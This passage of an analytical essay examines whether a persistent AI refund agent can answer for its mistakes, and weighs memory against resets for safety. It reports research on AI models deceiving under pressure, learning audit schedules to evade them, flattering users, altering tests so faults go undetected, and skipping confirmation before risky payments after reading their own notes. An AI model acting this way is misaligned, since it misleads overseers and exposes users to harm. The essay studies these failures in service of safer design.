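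The point about randomness is correct but does little to support the conclusion. The shop could set Max to pick the likeliest piece of text every time, and Keshet would still deny that it chose anything. The argument depends on the claim that a system that works by learned probabilities cannot also mean what it says. That claim doesn't follow from how the system works, just as a description of someone's neurons doesn't show that she had no reasons. When Claude planned its rhyme for "grab it", it seemed to be doing more than "predicting the next piece of text" suggests. Keshet also describes training as learning to continue human text, with no sampling until the model is in use, but developers now also train models on the results of the models' own attempts, as Cursor does with Composer.

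Keshet answers that even the right internal organisation would not show that a system's states mean anything to it, and suggests that words get their meaning through contact with the world. A year of work might give Max a little of that contact. When Max approves a refund, the customer gets money back, and Max later reads what the customer thought of it. This contact is limited because it all reaches Max as text, but it is more than a model gets from reading about refunds.

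Memory is more clearly relevant to one of Keshet's examples. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no ability to reconcile the two. This is partly because it has no access to either conversation during the other. An agent with a record of both could notice the conflict and decide which view to keep. We would still not know whether it regarded that view as binding, so memory does not answer that part of Keshet's objection.

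### A lasting record without a lasting bearer

Afshin Khadangi's *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* raises a doubt about whether there would be one Max for the year's records to belong to. The paper is about which physical process, if any, could be conscious, and it uses "liability" for a causal relation, not a legal or moral one. A process bears liability in this sense if it meets four conditions:

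- Each of its states leads physically to the next, in an unbroken chain.
- The process itself settles what happens next, and an outside controller does not do all of this for it.
- What it settles now affects the conditions under which it decides later.
- Those effects stay with that process and do not pass to a substitute.

Ordinary chatbots do not meet this condition, because the software ends the process that wrote one reply, starts another and loads the stored notes into it. The character continues although the process does not. As Khadangi writes, "A persona can persist because infrastructure remembers it." Changing the weights is not enough either, because the software can load the new weights into a replacement too. A system fails the condition if it actually continues by replacement, but not merely because an unused backup exists. Max in December might therefore be one bearer or several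 hundred, depending on how the shop's engineers restarted it, and Max and the customer might both be unable to tell.

Khadangi tested such a replacement on four open models. In each of 12 trials, the software saved the state of a computation, shut down the process and resumed the computation in a new one. The probabilities of the next piece of text and the model's internal activity exactly matched those of the original computation. Khadangi concludes that copying a state is not the same as continuing a process.

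The experiment also suggests the best reply. If the break makes no difference to anything Max knows, says or does, it is hard to see why it should decide whether Max can answer for Monday's actions. The boundary between a pause and a replacement is also unclear. Khadangi allows a process to pause and resume without losing its continuity, but a hibernating laptop, which saves its memory to disk, switches off and later rebuilds its state, could arguably fall on either side.

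If Max can suffer, the break could matter a great deal, because the shop might be hurting a new process for what an earlier one did. As with copies of a session, this is a reason to be cautious about punishment, but it doesn't justify excusing the new process from the review.

### Whether blame fades as the agent changes

A year of nightly training might leave Max very different from the agent that misread the warranty. If Max was blameworthy for that mistake, it still would be, according to Clarke's *Still Guilty*. Clarke holds that someone who is blameworthy for an act always remains so, even if he has lost every state of mind that led to it or has felt all the remorse he should.

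Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, argue that blameworthiness can diminish. On the leading theories of personal identity, a man can remain the same person while every distinctive trait he had is gradually replaced. If being the same person were enough to keep him blameworthy, he would stay so however much he changed. On Fazeli's account of their view, blaming someone represents him as having a certain flaw, so the blame becomes inaccurate once the flaw is gone. On this view, a man who cheated at school and has since become honest is no longer to blame for the cheating. Becoming less reckless would not have made him less blameworthy unless recklessness was why he cheated.

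Clarke objects that this view implies Hitler stopped being blameworthy when he died, because death removes all of a person's flaws. According to Fazeli, Matheson (2024) replies that we blame the dead as they were when alive. Fazeli finds this unsatisfying and proposes instead that being blameworthy means deserving harm for what one did, and that blameworthiness fades as one receives that harm. The harm must come from someone who intends to give the wrongdoer what he deserves, but the wrongdoer need not feel it. On this theory, a financial adviser who never reforms becomes less blameworthy when a client he misled tells others and ruins his reputation. Reform alone does not make him less blameworthy, because it is not obviously a harm.

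Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Max was blameworthy for Monday. The three views then disagree about what could change that.

| What happens to Max | Clarke | Khoury and Matheson | Fazeli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining removes the flaw | Still blameworthy | No longer blameworthy | Still blameworthy |
| It receives the harm it deserves but keeps the flaw | Still blameworthy | Still blameworthy | No longer blameworthy |
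| The shop deletes its notes and the flaw remains | Still blameworthy | Still blameworthy | Still blameworthy |

Losing its memory would not make Max less blameworthy on any of these views, and retraining would do so only on Khoury and Matheson's. Fazeli could count retraining as deserved harm if it set back Max's interests and the shop did it for that reason, but a shop that retrains its agent usually just wants fewer complaints. If Max has no interests, it cannot deserve harm, so on Fazeli's theory it was never blameworthy.

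Khoury and Matheson's view fits best with the reason for retraining an agent, but it oddly implies that the shop could end Max's blameworthiness overnight without Max having understood or regretted anything. People who reform usually bring about some of the change themselves. Those who think history matters could say that only changes produced by the agent's own understanding count towards ending its blameworthiness, which is the same test that separates its learning from repair. Clarke's view avoids the problem, and it is less harsh than it sounds because, as Fazeli notes, blameworthiness gives us a reason to blame someone that other reasons can outweigh. We could think the retrained Max is still blameworthy and see no point in telling it so.

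Complaints could also fall without Max meeting Khoury and Matheson's standard. Max may have misread the warranty because it tends to answer before checking which document it has opened. Training on Monday's case could teach it the right answer for that product without changing the habit. Max would then still have the flaw that led to the mistake, so on their view it would still be to blame.

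## Agents built to forget: the safety case and its cost to accountability

If the shop lets Max run for a year without a reset, the agent can answer for its decisions much better but becomes harder to test. Resetting it every night would avoid some of the risk. The case for nightly resets draws on two ideas that are easy to confuse.

### Forgetting the past and ignoring the future

A stateless agent carries nothing over from earlier sessions, while a myopic agent doesn't care what happens after the current one. An agent can be either one without being the other. A session of Max could start with no record of Monday and still want the shop to prosper next year. Another agent could remember ten years of warranty claims and care only about pleasing the customer it is talking to now.

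Statelessness alone does not stop an agent from working towards a distant goal. Every session runs on the same weights, so if those weights lead the agent to pursue such a goal in one session, they may well do so in the next, even if the agent has no record of the first.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger co-wrote, illustrates myopia with a button that gives an agent 1 point in this session but takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent presses it because it cares only about the current session. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for a better result later, much as a deceptive AI might behave well in training so that people would trust it afterwards. Researchers who worry about deception would therefore prefer an agent that always presses the button.

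However, even a myopic agent might refrain from pressing, because it could reason that all its sessions think alike. The previous session probably made the same choice, so the agent would probably end up with 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses and 0 if it refrains. This reasoning requires no memory of the previous session, though an agent that considers only what its own choice can cause would still press.

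Uncertainty about which session it is in can have the same effect on an agent. Suppose that pressing the button takes 10 points from every session after the thousandth. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being in one of those sessions has a selfish reason to refrain. A stateless agent cannot count its earlier sessions, so forgetting might make it less reliably myopic. Training an agent only on immediate rewards also does not guarantee that it will think only about the present.

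### From bounded services to lasting agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, rather than the single superintelligent agent with its own goals that much early writing on AI risk imagined. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, such a service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation system may draw on extensive knowledge of chemistry and history, but its job ends once it has translated the text.

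Drexler expected services to keep learning. Developers would gather experience from many copies, including users' criticism, and use it to improve the service. Cursor's updates to Composer and version D of the refund case work roughly this way. Under this arrangement, the developer answers for what the service did.

Drexler returned to the proposal four years later, with large language models in mind, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. By 2026, however, developers had given such models their own files, schedules and credentials. An OpenClaw agent, for example, wakes every 30 minutes to check its task list, rather than ending with its task as the proposed services would.

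The debate about myopia has also changed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) separates AIs that want reward, deployment or something close to them from schemers, which want influence for what it would let them achieve. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that the first kind may be so easily satisfied that other AIs, or people seeking power, could win them over. Modest wants therefore don't guarantee loyalty. If Max cared only about ending each conversation with a happy customer, anyone persistent enough could talk it into a refund.

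### What a reset protects against

Designers of a resetting agent need to consider only one session at a time. As *Always-On Agents* puts the argument, the agent behaves well if its current prompt is clean and it makes only authorised tool calls. Testers can repeatedly start it from the same empty context, and their findings should apply to the next session too. By contrast, nobody can test in advance how Max will behave with a particular year of notes.

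The survey also names five conditions that a persistent agent should meet. Four correspond to the survey's questions about a stored item's authority, scope, origin and reversibility, and the fifth is that deleting an item should remove every copy of it. A resetting agent meets all five trivially because it stores nothing.

Resets also limit how long some errors last, because no later session can mistake Monday's note for an established fact, as one might in version C. Redwood Research and *MemHarmBench* (2026) point out that stored text can also carry unwanted goals or outsiders' instructions into later sessions. But a reset doesn't fix a fault in the weights, which every session shares, or return the customer's $240.

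An agent that starts each session afresh will also struggle to carry out a plan that takes weeks. This protection weakens as sessions grow longer, because an agent that runs for days can do a lot of planning in one session.

Forgetting mid-task can itself be dangerous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that when an agent's context fills up and software summarises it, the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". It cites the agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox as an example. If that is right, the agent was mistaken when it later told her that it had remembered her instruction and broken it. A safety rule should therefore be stored where the software reloads it every turn.

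### DeChant's four principles

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) is mostly a forecast of the dangers and benefits that would follow if agents could remember particular events they had taken part in.

One danger of memory is deception. Any agent can deny having done something, but to keep up a false story for weeks it has to remember what it did and what it has told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad to write on. An agent that remembers past safety audits might also learn when they happen and what they cover, and use this to evade them.

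Memories can also mislead an agent that means no harm. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbours. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot goes into the neighbours' flat by itself for sugar, because it missed that the owner had asked permission.

On the other hand, people cannot watch everything an agent does, and they could use its memories to learn what it did and help explain why. Memory also gives people an unusual means of control. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own history isn't published, so people can choose how much of it the agent sees.

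DeChant proposes four principles:

- People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
- Users should be able to add or delete memories.
- Memories should be in a form that users can detach from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

OpenClaw's text files satisfy the first three principles well but violate the fourth. The fourth matters most for accountability because, without it, an agent that reports on its own performance could make its results look better by changing the record.

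DeChant's second principle, that users should have complete control over an agent's memory, is more troublesome because the "user" in the refund case is the shop. The shop could delete Monday's promise from Max's memory or add 200 invented stories about dishonest customers. DeChant aims to protect people from agents, but accountability also has to protect customers from whoever runs the agent. The shop could be allowed to edit what Max reads as long as the protected log records each edit.

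### Whether agents will forget for long

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, doubts that capable agents will remain stateless. Herd compares a stateless agent to a person who cannot form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but even data entry goes better once a worker has learned which two fields people tend to swap. Paying an agent to solve the same problem every day is also wasteful.

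This prediction has held up well. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, but within a year OpenClaw agents were writing and revising theirs.

Herd also claims that memory can change an agent's alignment, meaning how well its goals fit what people want from it, because new beliefs can change what a goal requires. A child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian. An AI that tries to be helpful and honest to people might conclude that some AIs are people, store that conclusion, and apply its old values very differently. Developers would find it hard to block such beliefs without also blocking useful ones, such as which folder the reports go in.

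At the time, the evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Herd called for experiments. The economic argument is also compatible with Drexler's approach, since a business can benefit from what its agents learn without letting each agent decide what to remember. However, the business would have to wait longer for each improvement.

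### Harmless memories with harmful effects

Much can go wrong without any change in an agent's values. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary, well-meant interactions could make agents behave badly later, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In one set of tests, the agent did a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, the agent read the note and faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, where investigating would reveal a reason to check with the user. In one task, the user asked the agent to apply payment settings that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 went ahead every time when it had the note, but never in ten attempts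 without it.

The table shows the share of attempts in which each Claude model acted without checking, across 100 everyday tasks. Some sessions received the full transcript of the chore instead of the note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
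| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

GPT-5.6 also took more unsafe actions with notes. One reason is that agents turned permission for a single chore into a standing rule. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. Transcripts usually did less harm because they kept the original context, but for some models they did as much harm as notes on tasks where the agent worked through a batch of decisions.

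Other tests concerned honest feedback. When the weaker of two poems was supposedly the user's, Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 21% of the time, but this rose to 55% after a user in distress had asked for kindness. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 1% of sound arguments, and in about 60% after users complained that soft feedback had let their errors through.

In the last setting, agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests, so changing the test was the right fix. They then faced cases where the test was correct and the program was broken, for example by giving an unknown user an administrator's rights. In 82% of attempts with its notes, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory. On a separate benchmark of impossible coding tasks, notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74% but barely changed Fable 5's.

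Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out this failure, scripted the earlier interactions, and loaded the memory automatically, so the figures do not measure how often the failure happens in real use. Five of the six models also come from one company. But the comparison with no memory is clear evidence that an innocent note can undo an agent's caution.

The result about harsh feedback is especially relevant to blame. If the customer tells Max that it should have believed her, Max might write "trust customers about their warranties" and then approve invalid claims for months. Liang and colleagues suggest that a note should record the task, the occasion and who gave the permission, and that software should ask the user before doing anything irreversible based on a remembered preference. The second suggestion looks more dependable, because notes that read as narrow still led to unsafe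 actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes.

### Simulated drift

An agent might also go wrong gradually, without any single bad note. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) models how groups of agents could stray from their original behaviour over a long run. All its figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they are projections, not measurements of deployed agents.

In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Systems that had drifted badly completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. They also needed about three times as much human intervention, but that difference is partly a result of how Rath measures stability, since the index counts human interventions.

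In simulations, avoiding drifting agents and resetting them by clearing their context and restoring their starting instructions reduced drift by 63%. But systems with a database or structured log kept 21% more of their stability than those that relied on conversation history. If real agents behave the same way, it may be best to clear the conversation often and keep a structured record outside it.

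### Keeping the record without the motive

The memory that lets Max explain Monday's mistake could also lead it to hide the mistake. Promising to do something on Friday can give Max a reason to want to be running then. A penalty can deter Max only if Max cares about what it would lose, and some agents with something to lose may resist shutdown.

These features can be separated, though. Explaining a decision and keeping a promise require information, which somebody other than the agent can hold. Of the practices in the refund case, only deterring Max by penalizing it clearly requires it to care about its future. The shop can give up that deterrence and still restrict what Max may do. Several designs separate the information from the motive, and they affect the customer differently.

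| Design | Explaining Monday | Learning from the complaint | Keeping Friday's promise | Penalties and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log that only people can read | The manager can | If the manager changes the instructions | If the manager acts on it | Restrictions work; the shop's reputation has evidence behind it |
| Memory that Max can read but not edit | Max and the manager can | Yes, if someone else records the lesson | Yes, if something starts a session | Max also knows about past penalties |
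| Memory limited to one case | Yes, within that case | For this customer only | Yes | Little effect on Max's other cases |
| Memory with an expiry date | Until it expires | Until it expires | If it outlasts the deadline | Old penalties lapse; other people may still remember |
| Separate register of promises | Shows the promise, not the reason for the error | No | Yes | Customers can learn how many promises the shop keeps |

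In version B of the refund case, only people can read the log. Max can't revise it or use it to keep a false story consistent, and the customer gets the best evidence of what happened. But Max can learn from the log only what a manager passes on, and if it apologises, it is relying on someone else's account of what it did.

If Max can read its memory but not edit it, it can answer the customer directly. The software could save each transcript automatically and add corrections as new entries, marking the old ones as out of date. This does more to protect the record than to limit Max, because Max could still use the record to learn the pattern of the shop's inspections.

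Memory limited to one case works like a folder that Max can open only when dealing with this customer. If another customer tells Max not to bother with the small print, the remark stays in that other customer's folder. But the lesson from this customer's complaint also stays in her folder, so her neighbour may get the same wrong answer unless someone at the shop compares the folders.

Expiry dates suit permissions best. A permission such as "No need to ask me" could lapse as soon as Max finishes the chore, which would have prevented much of the harm in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. A promise has to last until the shop keeps it or the customer releases the shop from it. If everything expired after a day, Friday's deadline would be gone by Tuesday night. An open complaint should also pause expiry, or the shop could win disputes by waiting.

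A register would record each promise in full, and on Friday morning a scheduler would give the entry to a new session. That session could be both stateless and myopic, because it only has to review one warranty claim properly and doesn't need to remember Monday or care about Saturday. With the register and a protected log of what went wrong, the shop could keep the promise and answer for the mistake without an agent that persists between sessions. People would still need to notice repeated errors and correct the instructions or the model.

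### The customer's interest in deletion

The customer may want some of this forgotten too. Her conversation could include her address, her bank details and the reason she couldn't afford the repair. DeChant warns that people could use a household robot's memories to spy on others in the home, that companies could mine them for commercial information, and that governments could search them for signs of political dissent. An agent that keeps everything in case someone needs an explanation would be useful for all three purposes.

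*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default. For the shop, that could mean recording the product version, the wrong answer, the promise and the amount at stake, but not why she was short of money. As with Ash, the general lesson doesn't require personal details.

Deletion also has to include the copies. If she asks Max to forget her, the shop should remove her from its notes, its search index and any summary that mentions her.

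The protected log needs a different rule while her claim is open, because it may be her only proof of what Max told her. The shop could seal it so that only people handling the dispute, and no agents, can read it. Once the shop has repaid her or the time for a claim has passed, the shop should delete her details from the log as well. The shop should not be able to delete them earlier to protect her privacy unless she agrees, since she is the one who would lose the $240.
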